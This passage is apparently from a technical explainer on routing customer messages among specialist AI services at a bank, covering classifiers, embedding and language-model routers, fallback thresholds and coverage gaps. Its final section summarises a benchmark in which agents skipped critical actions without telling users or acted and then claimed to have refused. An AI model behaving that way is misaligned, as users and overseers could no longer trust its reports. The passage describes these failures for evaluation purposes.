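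The agent also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might choose well among all the tools without help. But even GPT-5.5 did worse with a full catalogue in the EarthVerse study. The registry system has some protection against committing too early, the weakness of EarthVerse's workflow router, because it has a fifth intent for questions that don't fit one kind of task. For example, a question about the ten largest companies and the people on their boards requires both rankings and connections, and a strict choice between the first four intents would withhold one set of tools.

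At the bank, an agent handling fund facts would have a tool for looking up published figures but no payment tool. If the router mistakenly sends it a payment instruction, the worst likely result is a useless answer. Tools still need their own checks, even when they are left off an agent's list. The registry system separately blocks database commands that create, merge or delete records, and the bank's payment service needs to check permissions whichever layer a request comes from.

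### Six requests at the bank

With the entries written, the bank can try its rules on requests that more than one scope could claim.

| Request | Competing scopes | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What does it cost to use my card abroad?" | Card support, general model | The narrower scope wins | Card support |
| "How much did the Northern fund earn me last year?" | Fund facts, account analysis | Requests that need the customer's own data go to account analysis | Account analysis |
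| "Is the Northern fund's 0.4% charge low enough for me to buy it?" | Investment advice, fund facts | Regulated layer first | Investment advice |
| "Has the Northern fund been worth it for me?" | Investment advice, fund facts, account analysis | Regulated layer first | Investment advice, which may pass it down |
| "Move my savings into whichever fund suits me best" | Investment advice, protected operations | A recommendation comes before any operation that depends on it | Investment advice; no money moves until the customer chooses a fund and confirms |
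| "How much have I lost on the Northern fund, and should I sell it?" | Investment advice, account analysis | Linked requests stay together under the stricter layer | Investment advice, which gets the figure from account analysis |

The rules in the first section left open where the fourth request should go. The advice entry now includes opinions on whether a holding is worth having, so the request goes to investment advice. Some customers who make this request will only want to know what they earned, and the bank's caution adds a step for them. If the records show that nearly everyone who makes the request wants only that figure, the owner can narrow the entry.

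The fifth request needs its own rule because both services are in the regulated layer and neither service's scope contains the other's. Without it, a router might classify the request as an instruction to move money and send it to protected operations, leaving the payment service to select a fund.

### Requests with two intents

A customer who writes "How much have I lost on the Northern fund, and should I sell it?" is asking for a calculation and for advice. The bank can split the message, ask the customer what they want, or send all of it to investment advice.

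If the router splits the message, account analysis works out the loss and investment advice handles the rest. Each service does what it is good at, and the customer gets the figure quickly. But the second half makes no sense alone, because "it" refers to a fund named in the first half, so the advice service needs the whole message. The figure may also arrive well before the advice. A customer who reads that they have lost £900, and then has to answer six questions about their circumstances, may sell before finishing them.

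Asking the customer achieves little here, although it is easy for the bank and avoids a wrong guess. The customer has already made both wishes clear, so a menu offering "a figure, a recommendation or both" just makes them repeat themselves.

Sending the whole message to investment advice produces one answer under one set of rules. The advice service can call account analysis as a tool and put the loss in context. But the customer has to wait for the stricter process to get a simple figure, and gets neither answer if the advice service is down. Investment advice is still the best choice for this message, because the loss is directly relevant to the decision to sell.

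A complaint should not always take the whole message. Suppose a customer writes, "You charged me twice for a cash withdrawal and I want it put right. Also, what's my balance?" The first part is a complaint, the second is a lookup, and neither answer depends on the other. If the whole message were handled as a complaint, the customer might wait days for the balance while someone investigated the charge. The router should split the message, answer the balance question at once, and give the complaints team the full text in case the balance matters.

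The system should ask the customer when the parts of a request affect each other and the customer hasn't made clear how. "Close my savings account and send my landlord £400" contains two protected operations. If the rent should come from the savings account, closing it first will make the payment fail. The order of the layers doesn't determine which operation goes first, because both belong to the same layer, and a mistake may be hard to reverse. Asking which account the rent should come from is enough to resolve the ambiguity.

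The bank can add this rule for compound requests to the catalogue. The router splits a message if each part can be answered fully without the other, keeps it whole under the stricter layer if one answer affects the other, and asks the customer if the order or the link is unclear and the system is about to act. If one part is regulated and the router can't tell whether the parts are linked, it should keep the message whole, because needlessly delaying a balance enquiry does less harm than giving advice based on only half of what the customer wrote.

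## Matching a request and deciding when nothing matches

The catalogue lists which service should handle each kind of request, but customers write in ordinary text, so the router has to estimate which entry a message belongs to. It picks the specialist that fits best, then decides whether the fit is good enough. Off-topic messages, which fall outside every specialist's scope, should go to the general model.

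Specialist recall is the share of in-scope requests that the router sends to the correct specialist, and general recall is the share of off-topic requests that it sends to the general model. Neither figure is very informative alone, because a router that sends everything to the general model has a general recall of 100% and a specialist recall of zero.

### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

A fixed rule is a condition written by a programmer, such as "if the message contains an amount in pounds and the word 'send' or 'pay', choose protected operations". The router checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. This is almost instant, gives the same result every time, and lets anyone see why a message went where it did. Rules work especially well for signals other than free text, such as a customer pressing a "Make a payment" button, because the customer has already chosen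 the service.

On free text, rules match some requests they shouldn't and miss others they should match. The word "card" sends the retirement card request to card support, while "Can you get this month's rent over to Dave?" goes to the general model because it contains neither an amount nor a listed verb. Adding more words to match the rent message also produces more false matches like the retirement card.

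A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. The bank collects past messages, marks the correct specialist for each, and trains a model to score every specialist. Simple classifiers use only which words occur, not their order. Larger ones start from an encoder, a language model that converts the whole text into numbers instead of generating more text.

How a classifier turns its scores into probabilities can determine whether it rejects an off-topic message. Suppose the retirement card gets raw scores of −2 for card support, −3 for complaints and −4 for account analysis, all of which mean a poor fit. The usual last step, called softmax, rescales these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, here 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Card support then passes a threshold of 0.5, but only because the other two fit even worse. If the classifier instead converts each score separately, the probabilities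 are 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02, and the same threshold rejects all three.

A classifier can route requests only to the specialists in its training data. When the bank adds its service for cards abroad, it has to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

### Comparing the message with descriptions

Other matchers need only a written description of each specialist. A bi-encoder handles the description and the message separately. Before launch, it turns each description into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. When a message arrives, it turns that into a vector u as well and compares it with each stored vector v by cosine similarity:

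cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The router ranks the specialists by this number. It runs the encoder once per message, however many specialists there are, and adding a specialist means writing one more description. But the encoder compresses the message separately from the descriptions, so it can lose the detail that distinguishes two services. "What does the Northern fund charge?" and "Is the Northern fund's charge low enough for me to buy it?" share most of their words and may end up with very similar vectors.

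A cross-encoder reads the message and one description together and outputs a single score for the pair. It is usually more accurate because it can relate words in the message directly to words in the description, such as "for me to buy" to "recommendations" in the advice entry. But it needs a separate pass for each specialist, so with 14 specialists every message takes 14 passes. ColBERT models are a compromise between cross-encoders and models that store one vector per description. They store a separate vector for each word fragment of a description, match every fragment of the message to its closest counterpart, and add up the similarities.

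### Asking a language model to name the destination

A language model can also both choose the specialist and decide when none fits. The router gives it the specialists' names and descriptions, the customer's message, and an instruction to reply with one name or "none". The model can follow written rules that a similarity score doesn't reflect, such as the catalogue's exclusions or an instruction to prefer the narrower of two services.

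Unlike a ranking, a language model can also reply with a sentence instead of a service's name, or invent a service, which leaves the router with nothing to act on. The order of the list can affect its choice too. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, reports that accuracy shifted by 12 to 22% when language models acting as judges saw the same options in a different order. A bi-encoder largely avoids this because it scores each option separately. With a language model, the bank can at least keep the order fixed, so that re-sorting the catalogue doesn't change where the same message goes.

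### The guarded query routing benchmark

*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) compares most of these methods on one test. The router has specialists for law, finance and health, and should reject everything else. The test contains 9,000 in-scope questions and 13,457 off-topic messages from seven datasets. The classifiers learned from in-scope examples only, because no builder can collect examples of everything people might type.

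The combined score is the harmonic mean of in-scope accuracy a and off-topic accuracy b, 2ab/(a + b), so it is low if either accuracy is low.

| Matcher | In-scope accuracy | Off-topic accuracy | Combined score | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier (fastText) | 95.8% | 68.9% | 80.1 | 0.09 ms |
| Word-based classifier (WideMLP) | 84.5% | 91.3% | 87.7 | 3.6 ms |
| Fine-tuned encoder (ModernBERT) | 99.9% | 19.7% | 33.0 | 8.8 ms |
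| Embedding similarity (MiniLM) | 90.0% | 42.5% | 57.7 | 35 ms |
| Language model (Llama 3.2 3B) | 26.4% | 99.8% | 41.7 | 47 ms |
| Language model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 95.7% | 88.0% | 91.7 | 63 ms |
| Language model (GPT-4o-mini) | 95.7% | 87.9% | 91.6 | 667 ms |

Two of the language models did best, but WideMLP, a small network whose only input is which words occur, came within four points of them in a fraction of the time. (GPT-4o-mini's time includes a call over the internet.) The fine-tuned encoder handled in-scope questions almost perfectly but accepted four out of five off-topic messages, even with a confidence threshold of 0.99. Testing a router only on in-scope questions would miss this failure.

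WideMLP's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold the builder sets. At 0.75, it got 93.7% of in-scope questions and 73.3% of off-topic messages right. Raising the threshold to 0.99 improved accuracy on off-topic messages by 18 percentage points but lowered it on in-scope questions by 9.

The embedding method scores poorly here partly because of the choice of test data. Five of the seven off-topic datasets consist of abusive or offensive messages, and each dataset counts equally in the average. MiniLM rejected only 23% of one set of toxic comments but 97% of ordinary web questions. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 91% of those web questions but only 46% of questions about machine learning, compared with 94% for WideMLP. A bank whose off-topic messages are mostly polite might therefore rank the methods differently. It can also expect more messages to go to the wrong specialist than in this test, because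 law, finance and health differ from each other much more than fund facts and account analysis do.

Training a classifier on embeddings works considerably better than relying on similarity alone. With the bge-small encoder, similarity alone rejected 35% of off-topic messages, while a classifier trained on the same vectors rejected 71% and also got more in-scope questions right.

The language models in that comparison are now old. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026) ran 22 open models on the same test in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*. The best, Gemma 3 27B, scored 96.0 and rejected 99% of the machine-learning questions that the earlier models had failed to reject. Qwen3.5 9B reached 94.6 in about 50 ms.

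Several small models still rejected nearly everything. Granite 4 Tiny refused 99.75% of off-topic messages but sent only 37% of in-scope questions to the right specialist. Šléher and colleagues suspect that such models often recognise the subject but fail to reply with one of the permitted labels. When a program added worked examples to the prompt, Granite's in-scope accuracy rose to 95%, which fits that explanation, but its off-topic accuracy fell to 67%. The same treatment damaged Qwen3.5 2B, whose combined score dropped from 90.6 to 70.4 because it started accepting off-topic messages. A prompt that improves one router can clearly ruin another, and the bank should repeat both measurements after every change. (All these figures come from single runs.)

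### Referring uncertain messages to a slower model

A confidence-based cascade combines a fast matcher with a more accurate language model. For every message, the matcher produces a match and a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the router accepts the match, and if not, the language model chooses the destination. Unlike the cascades in the first section, this one chooses a destination without drafting an answer.

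The savings add up when an agent has to choose a tool at every step of a long task. Roitman gives the example of 20 steps. With a fast matcher that takes 30 ms, routing takes 0.6 seconds in total, and with a language model that takes 500 ms, it takes 10 seconds. If the fast matcher refers a quarter of the steps, all 20 steps cost 30 ms and five of them cost another 500 ms:

20 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.1 seconds.

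*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a cascade runs its small model on every query. This takes more computation if the router measures uncertainty by running that model several times. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) describes a small classifier that processes the message repeatedly with random parts of its network switched off. The router refers the message if the results vary. Ten consecutive runs of 30 ms each would raise the total for 20 steps from 3.1 to 8.5 seconds and eliminate most of the saving.

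When the fast matcher refers a message to a language model, it can pass on a shortlist of likely matches. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), the language model either picks one of the classifier's top candidates or declares the message out of scope. The researchers taught it to recognize out-of-scope messages without collecting any, by giving it in-scope messages and leaving the correct answer off the list.

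*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) keeps the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 0.85. This shortened the list by about 80% on one dataset and 50% on another. The shortlist contained the right answer slightly more than 90% of the time, so the language model could not choose correctly in nearly one case in ten. The bank should put its regulated services on every shortlist, whatever probabilities the classifier gives them.

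A cascade works only if the fast matcher's confidence helps predict whether its match is correct. A matcher is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the matches it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for scoring educational assessments. A pair of Claude models cut costs by 76% and the median waiting time by 61% compared with using the large model for everything. A pair of Gemini models had measurably lower quality than the large model alone, because the smaller model's confidence was a poor predictor of whether it was right.

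Roitman describes two other ways a cascade can fail. If the fast matcher is hardly better than chance, the cascade refers almost everything and saves nothing. In one study of models that grade answers, a cascade of this kind referred at least 92% of cases. The two models may also make the same mistakes. In another grading study, language models repeated about 96% of a fast model's most confident errors. Neither study concerned routing, but the bank can check for both problems by running its two matchers on the same labelled messages. Roitman gives 10 to 30% as a common referral rate but notes that nobody has independently verified this across applications.

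Even a good cascade doesn't review mistakes that the matcher makes with high confidence. If the matcher scores fund facts at 0.93 for a question that asks for advice, the message never reaches the language model. The check on the regulated layer should therefore run even when the matcher is confident in a domain specialist.

### When the best match is not good enough

Bi-encoders and cross-encoders always rank some specialist first, even when none fits the request, as with "Help me word a retirement card for a colleague." In *ADAPT*, Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for deciding when to ignore the top-ranked specialist and fall back on the general model.

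Their rule ignores how high the top score is and looks at how far it stands out. If s₁ to s_K are the scores of the K specialists, the gap is the highest score minus the median, the middle value once the scores are in order:

g = max(s₁, …, s_K) − median(s₁, …, s_K).

When a message belongs to one specialist, that specialist's score is usually much higher than the others, but the scores tend to be similar when no specialist fits. Here are invented scores for two messages to the bank.

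| Specialist | "What does it cost to use my card abroad?" | "Help me word a retirement card for a colleague" |
|---|---|---|
| Card support | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Account analysis | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Complaints | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Protected operations | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Fund facts | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Investment advice | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Median | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Gap | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The router then compares the gap with a threshold that depends on the number of specialists:

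T(K) = c₀ + c₁ ln K.

It uses the top specialist if the gap exceeds T(K) and the general model otherwise. The constants c₀ and c₁ depend on the scoring model. If they are 0.02 and 0.08 at the bank (again invented), the threshold for six specialists is 0.02 + 0.08 × 1.79, or about 0.16. The card question, with a gap of 0.39, goes to card support, while the retirement card, at 0.14, goes to the general model.

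If the bank had set its threshold when it had only three specialists, the value would have been about 0.11. If nobody had changed it since, the retirement card would now go to card support. Srun and colleagues set out to fix this failure. In all 14 scoring models they tested, the gaps of off-topic messages grew as they added specialists, so a fixed threshold let more of these messages through.

Much of this probably happens because each new specialist gives an off-topic message another chance to get a high score by accident, which raises the maximum but hardly moves the median. If the scores were independent and exponentially distributed, the average maximum of K scores would be proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which grows almost exactly like ln K. Real specialists' scores are not independent, and Srun and colleagues chose the logarithm because it fitted their measurements, without comparing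 it with other curves. On this curve, each extra specialist raises the threshold by less than the one before. Going from 3 to 4 specialists raises it about four times as much as going from 13 to 14.

Developers could also avoid thresholds by describing the general model as another specialist and ranking it with the others. Srun and colleagues object that its description would have to cover everything the specialists don't, from travel to small talk. Roitman adds that some fast decision models rarely choose "none of the above" even when nothing fits, while others choose it when a good option is available.

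### Calibrating the threshold

To find c₀ and c₁, Srun and colleagues used 100 off-topic messages and 14 specialists, each covering one academic subject from MMLU. A language model wrote each specialist's description from sample questions. They tested every possible group of 3 to 8 specialists, including 364 groups of three and 3,003 groups of eight. For each group, they calculated the gap for all 100 messages and took the 90th percentile, the value that 90% of the gaps don't exceed. They averaged these percentiles across groups of the same size to get one cutoff per pool size, then fitted the curve to the six cutoffs. They left pools of 10, 12 and 14 out of the fit to test whether the curve held for larger pools.

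The bank could follow the same procedure without labelling any in-scope requests, because the constants depend only on off-topic messages. However, Srun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile by comparing the options on labelled specialist questions.

| Percentile | Specialist recall | General recall |
|---|---|---|
| 85th | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| 90th | 85.2% | 92.1% |
| 95th | 82.1% | 96.8% |
| 99th | 74.8% | 99.1% |

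The average of the two recalls is highest at the 95th percentile. The paper prefers the 90th because wrongly rejecting a specialist question "loses an answer the user asked for". Fallback does less harm at a bank whose general model answers most card questions well, so that bank might choose the 95th for its domain layer.

### ADAPT against language models

For the main test, Srun and colleagues used 100 new questions per specialist and 300 off-topic messages, half from bank customers and half from a general collection. They compared the 14 scoring models with six language models that received all the descriptions and replied with a name or a code for "none". These are some of the overall accuracy results.

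| Router | Type | 3 specialists | 8 specialists | 14 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-large | Bi-encoder | 91.7% | 82.8% | 69.0% |
| Reason-ModernColBERT | ColBERT | 91.7% | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | Cross-encoder | 97.5% | 87.6% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 77.7% | 73.9% | 66.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | Language model | 71.2% | 86.6% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | Language model | 96.3% | 92.6% | 86.9% |

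The best cross-encoder beat every language model when there were only three specialists to choose from. With 14, most routers were much less accurate, and Qwen3 32B led by about five points. Phi-4 improved at first as the list grew, because with a short list it had often included an explanation in its reply, which counted as wrong.

The bi-encoder took about 14 ms per message however many specialists there were, and the ColBERT model about 16 ms. The time for a cross-encoder, mxbai-rerank-large, rose from 28 ms with three specialists to 60 ms with 14. Qwen3-Reranker-4B was roughly 45 times faster than Qwen3 32B and used about a fiftieth of the energy. But Qwen3 32B generated reasoning before each answer, so much of that difference comes from the reasoning, and a language model that only names a service would come closer to the reranker. Srun and colleagues tested each language model with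 only one prompt, without examples, and they tested no frontier model.

The test is somewhat easy because the specialists' questions come from exams and the off-topic messages from customer service, so the two differ in style as well as subject. At a real bank, a customer would ask about a card fee and a retirement card in much the same style.

Most of that advantage disappears in a second test, where the specialists are nine medical specialties and the off-topic messages are exam questions on history, algebra, business ethics and marketing. With the same constants, the six scoring models in this test sent 60 to 96% of off-topic questions to the general service with three specialists, and 74 to 99% with nine. The overall accuracy of the best of them, mxbai-rerank-large, fell from 80.4 to 73.3%, while that of Qwen3 32B barely changed, from 84.2 to 83.2%.

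Besides rejecting off-topic questions, a router has to send the remaining ones to the right specialty. With three specialties, bge-large did this for 34% of the medical questions. Fitting the constants to the medical data raised this to 48% but lowered general recall from 96% to 87%. The other models changed less, but this result is reason enough for the bank to calibrate on its own messages.

### What overall accuracy hides

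The clearest evidence for an adjustable threshold comes from comparing it with a fixed one that Srun and colleagues set for three specialists. The results below are for bge-large with 14 specialists.

| Threshold | Overall accuracy | Specialist recall | General recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 66.1% | 73.4% | 32.0% |
| Adjusted to 14 specialists | 69.0% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

Overall accuracy differs by only three points, so it barely reflects the fixed threshold's failure to stop two thirds of the off-topic messages. With 14 specialists, the test contains 1,400 in-scope questions and 300 off-topic messages, so off-topic messages make up less than a fifth of the total.

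Accuracy can also hide the opposite failure. In the medical test with three specialties, bge-large misrouted two thirds of the medical questions but still had an overall accuracy of 73%. The test had 180 medical questions and 300 off-topic ones, so a router that sent everything to the general service would have scored 62.5%.

Suppose the bank had a router like bge-large with 14 specialists and received 10,000 requests, 2,000 of them off-topic. Moving from the fixed to the adjusted threshold would send 1,440 off-topic requests to the general model instead of 640, so 800 fewer would wrongly reach a specialist. Among the 8,000 in-scope requests, about 400 more would miss the right specialist. The number of correct routes rises by 400, but the gain depends on the mix. If off-topic requests make up a share f of the total, accuracy improves only if

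0.40f > 0.05(1 − f),

which requires f to be above about 11%. With 500 off-topic requests instead of 2,000, the bank would correct 200 routes and spoil 475.

These errors also differ in how often they lead to a wrong answer. Raising the threshold never changes which specialist ranks first, so all 400 of the extra misses go to the general model. With the illustrative figures from the break-even calculation, the general model answers 85% of such requests correctly and the right specialist 92%, so the misses add 28 wrong answers. If the general model would answer 85% of the 800 off-topic requests correctly and a specialist 40%, the higher threshold prevents 360 wrong answers, which makes it clearly worthwhile for ordinary subjects.

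### Where a single threshold falls short

Raising the threshold also affects regulated subjects. If 200 of the 8,000 in-scope requests are for investment advice and specialist recall falls by five points for them too, ten more of them will go to a general model that doesn't apply the rules on advice.

The gap also works poorly when scopes overlap, especially in a small layer. Suppose the router scores "Move my savings into whichever fund suits me best" against the three regulated services and gets 0.80 for investment advice, 0.78 for protected operations and 0.30 for complaints. The median of three scores is the second highest, so the gap is only 0.02, and the router reports no match even though two services match strongly. Ranking all six specialists together avoids this problem because the median then falls among the low scores. Srun and colleagues tested only single-intent queries that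 belong to exactly one specialist or to none, so their results don't show how often such overlaps cause trouble.

For the regulated layer, the bank could instead give each service its own minimum score. For advice, it would score a sample of labelled requests and set the minimum low enough to catch 99% of them. If that minimum were 0.55, the question about the fund's 0.4% charge, which scored 0.61 for advice, would count as advice no matter how high it scored for fund facts. If a message reaches the minimum for two regulated services, the bank uses the catalogue's precedence rules to choose between them. A message that reaches none of the minimums goes on to the domain layer, where the gap test can determine whether any specialist fits.

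With separate minimums, too, false matches become more likely as the catalogue grows. If each of three regulated services wrongly accepts 4% of harmless requests and the errors are independent, at least one of them will accept about 12% of those requests. With ten such services, the figure is about 34%. The bank therefore has to measure the false-match rate of the whole layer each time it adds a service.

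In the domain layer, too, recall depends on what the specialists cover as well as how many there are. With the adjusted threshold, bge-large's general recall stayed at 89% when the pool grew from 8 to 10 specialists, then dropped to 73% at 12. The last two added were marketing and sociology, and recall plausibly fell because bank customers' questions resemble the marketing description. T(K) can't correct for this because it treats every new specialist alike. A new bank service with a broad description could cause a similar drop, so the bank should test it against recent off-topic messages before release.

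Srun and colleagues expect the method to reach a limit as the catalogue grows. Adding specialists brings the gaps for in-scope and off-topic messages closer together, and once they overlap heavily, no threshold can separate them. They tested at most 14 specialists, so they can't say at what size that happens. They propose choosing a group of specialists first and then a member of the group, which keeps each comparison small. They haven't tested this, and it could commit to a subject too early, as the EarthVerse workflow router did.

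## Finding the requests that reach the wrong layer

Suppose a customer types "I've got £20,000 sitting there doing nothing. What would you do in my shoes?" This is a request for investment advice, but it doesn't mention a fund, a holding, or anything to buy or sell. If it scores 0.48 for advice and the minimum is 0.55, the router passes it to the domain layer, finds no match there either, and sends it to the general model. The model replies with a plausible plan for investing the money. The bank has now given advice without applying its rules on advice. Nobody there has a reason to look at the conversation, because the router recorded a valid route, the model answered, and the customer is pleased.

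A coverage gap is a group of requests that fall under the bank's special rules but that the router doesn't send to the regulated layer. When these requests reach the general model, they usually cause no error, because the model accepts every request and can write a reply to almost all of them. Mistakes in the other direction are much easier to notice. If the router sends "Help me word a retirement card" to the payment service, the service finds no payee or amount, rejects the call and logs an error. If the router sends a question about charges to the advice service, the service asks about the customer's income, and the customer may well complain.

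A better general model can make the gap harder to notice, because customers rarely complain about good answers. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) describes a similarly unnoticed failure in systems that choose between a small model and a strong one. In its example, both models give the same wrong answer to a question about a biome, and the paper recommends telling users when no available model is confident. Such a warning would not catch the £20,000 question, because a general model can be confident, and even correct, about a subject that the bank doesn't want it to handle.

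### The Adaptive Minds routing tests

*Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2026) measures how often a router finds the right specialist when a request doesn't name its subject. The specialists are 30 adapters, small sets of extra parameters that each adapt one shared model to a subject such as medicine or database queries. The shared model also acts as the router. It reads the adapters' descriptions and either picks one or leaves the request to the base model, which is the shared model without an adapter.

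They first wrote 60 test queries by hand. The router chose a suitable adapter for 98.3% of them, compared with 31.7% for a keyword matcher. Where several adapters covered the same subject, any of them counted as correct. They then took 100 queries from each of six existing test sets, none written with the router in mind.

| Queries | Typical telltale words | Sent to the matching specialist |
|---|---|---|
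| Hand-written | Names of subjects and tools | 98.3% |
| Removing personal data | "redact" | 93% |
| Shell commands | "grep", "sed" | 97% |
| Sequence diagrams | "sequence diagram" | 96% |
| Text patterns | "regex" | 94% |
| Database questions in plain English | None | 23% |
| Neutrally worded function-calling requests | None | 1% |

A function-calling specialist turns a request into a structured instruction that a program can run. "Find me a flight from SFO to JFK" needs this specialist but contains none of its keywords, such as "API call" or "JSON". None of the 100 function-calling requests contained those keywords, and none of the 100 database questions contained the database specialist's keywords. In each of the four high-scoring sets, at least 85% of the queries contained a keyword.

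The hand-written queries were misleading because the people who wrote them had included explicit clues to the subject. Bank staff who write test requests with the catalogue open will probably do the same.

These results don't isolate the effect of wording, because the six sets also differ in subject and nobody tested the same request with and without its keywords. Elsewhere in the paper, Shekar and Krishnan report a routing rate of 95% for the same database questions, and they don't explain the difference from 23%. The router can sometimes choose correctly without obvious clues. On 300 ordinary-looking personal letters containing private details, it chose the redaction specialist 93% of the time. The test used a small model with 9 billion parameters, and a stronger one might infer more from a neutral request.

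### When deferring to the general model is right

Shekar and Krishnan regard most of the low scores as correct behaviour, because they designed the system to leave a query with the base model unless it explicitly calls for a specialist. Someone who asks "Who was Caspar David Friedrich's student?" wants a name, but the database specialist would write a query in SPARQL, a language for searching linked data. Shekar and Krishnan acknowledge that this design doesn't explain every miss, since some function-calling requests went to the wrong specialist instead of the base model.

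This defence holds if the general model can give users what they want and no rule requires a particular service to answer. The question about Friedrich meets both conditions if the model knows the name. The flight request fails the first, because a model that can't call a flight search can only guess or say it can't help. The £20,000 question fails the second, because the rules on advice apply even if the customer is happy with the general model's answer.

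Deferring to the general model is therefore reasonable for the bank's card support, since that model answers most card questions well, but not for the regulated layer, where the router must recognise what customers want even if they never name it. Shekar and Krishnan suggest richer descriptions or a router trained on the kind of messages it will receive, but tested neither.

### Wording and language

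A small change in wording can change where a request is routed. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) describes a system that sorts questions into clusters. It put "What is Žarko Petan's occupation based on the evidence provided?" in a cluster about careers, but a paraphrase that began "What does the evidence suggest" in a cluster about evidence. Similarly, a bank's router may recognise "I want to make a complaint" but miss the complaint in "I don't want to make a fuss, but you've charged me twice."

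Typing errors may matter less. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) found that corrupting 30% of the characters in test queries lowered accuracy by about 1 to 1.4 percentage points. Its routers choose between models, though, and a router that has to identify regulated subjects might lose more accuracy.

Customers also write in languages other than the one in the catalogue. *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) tested routers on 322 support messages in 12 languages. The routers had to assign each message to billing, technical support or "other", using English descriptions of these categories. Without fine-tuning, a multilingual router was right on 77% of all messages, but only 63% of those in Indian scripts. Fine-tuning on similar messages raised the best system to 97%. A language model wrote all the messages and labels, so real customers' messages may be harder to classify.

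A router that does well on one kind of text can do much worse on another. A fine-tuned English router correctly routed 96% of messages that mixed English with another language, but only 74% of messages written wholly in another language. *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026) found that mixing languages in a query substantially reduced search quality, and that cross-encoders were no more robust to this than other methods, despite needing more computation.

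Translating parts of the catalogue may not help. In *SEATauBench* (2026), agents completed 68% of tasks when all tool descriptions were in English and 55% when they were in five languages. The bank would probably do better to keep the catalogue in one language and test the router separately on each language its customers use.

### Subjects that change during a conversation

In WildChat, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, 41% have more than one turn. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router can misread these conversations. After a discussion of COVID symptoms, "what should I eat?" is a question about diet during illness, but a router that uses only the latest message misses that context. If it uses the whole conversation, a long earlier answer, such as a page of code, can outweigh the new question. If it retrieves only the most similar earlier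 turns, it may leave out the symptoms because they share few words with a question about food. *SWRouter* (2026) adds that the history may include goals the user has abandoned and assumptions they have corrected.

Xue and colleagues built a router that learns how much of the conversation history to use for each message. It cut costs by up to 20% compared with the best existing router at the same quality. However, the test covered how the router chose between models, not whether it could detect a new and regulated subject.

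The bank could miss a request for advice by relying too much on the conversation history or by ignoring it. After ten messages about card fees, a customer writes "And would you stay in the Northern fund?" The latest message is enough to identify this as a request for advice, but the history points to card support. Another customer discusses the fund's charges and then writes "So is that a yes?", which makes sense only with the history. The bank can run the regulated check on the latest message and again on the last few turns together, and accept a match from either, though this produces some extra false matches.

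### Outdated entries and unlisted subjects

A router can also miss requests because the bank has changed a product. Suppose the bank sells a savings account called Growth Pot and then starts investing the balances in funds. "Is Growth Pot right for me?" is now a request for investment advice, but in the router's stored examples Growth Pot is still an ordinary savings account.

Editing the catalogue may not correct a router that has learned from old examples. When Khan and K S rotated the names of the three departments, the accuracy of their best fine-tuned router fell to 7%. This suggests that it relied on what it had learned about the names in training rather than on the descriptions it was given. A trained router therefore needs retraining when a scope changes or the bank adds a service.

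Some subjects have no catalogue entry to edit. Suppose a customer writes to a bank, "I can't make my loan payment this month." The bank has rules on how staff must treat people in financial difficulty, but nobody added them to the catalogue, so the message goes to the general model, which suggests a budget. No fallback threshold can correct this, because the router has no suitable destination.

A request on an unlisted subject can also go to a specialist. When Shekar and Krishnan gave their router 198 graduate-level science questions that none of the adapters had trained on, it sent 168 of them to an adapter for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy fell from 33.8% for the base model to 13.1%, largely because the adapter wrote long explanations that didn't end in the required format. (With a newer base model, accuracy didn't change.) The failure was obvious immediately because the test required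 a strict format, but the bank has no similar check for a plausible reply about a missed loan payment.

### Whether the model can catch what the router missed

The general model is the last component that can stop a misrouted request. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents recognise that they shouldn't carry out a task. It gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task is feasible, and the other differs in a single detail that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. For example, the user wants to send a Slack message, but the agent has only email tools. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

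The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got only 59.5% of pairs right overall. Agents handled missing tools best, averaging 67%, with scores from 38% for GPT-4o to 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined every missing-tool task whose feasible partner they had completed. Agents averaged only 46% on tasks they should have stopped because of the possible consequences.

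Across all tasks that called for restraint, agents refused or asked in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7% they delivered a confident but wrong result. In 17.8% they skipped the critical action without telling the user, and in 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have refused. Each model did each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

These results probably overstate how well a general model would catch a request for investment advice. An agent can see from its tool list that it has no Slack tool, but a model needs no tool to write advice, so its list wouldn't reveal a problem.

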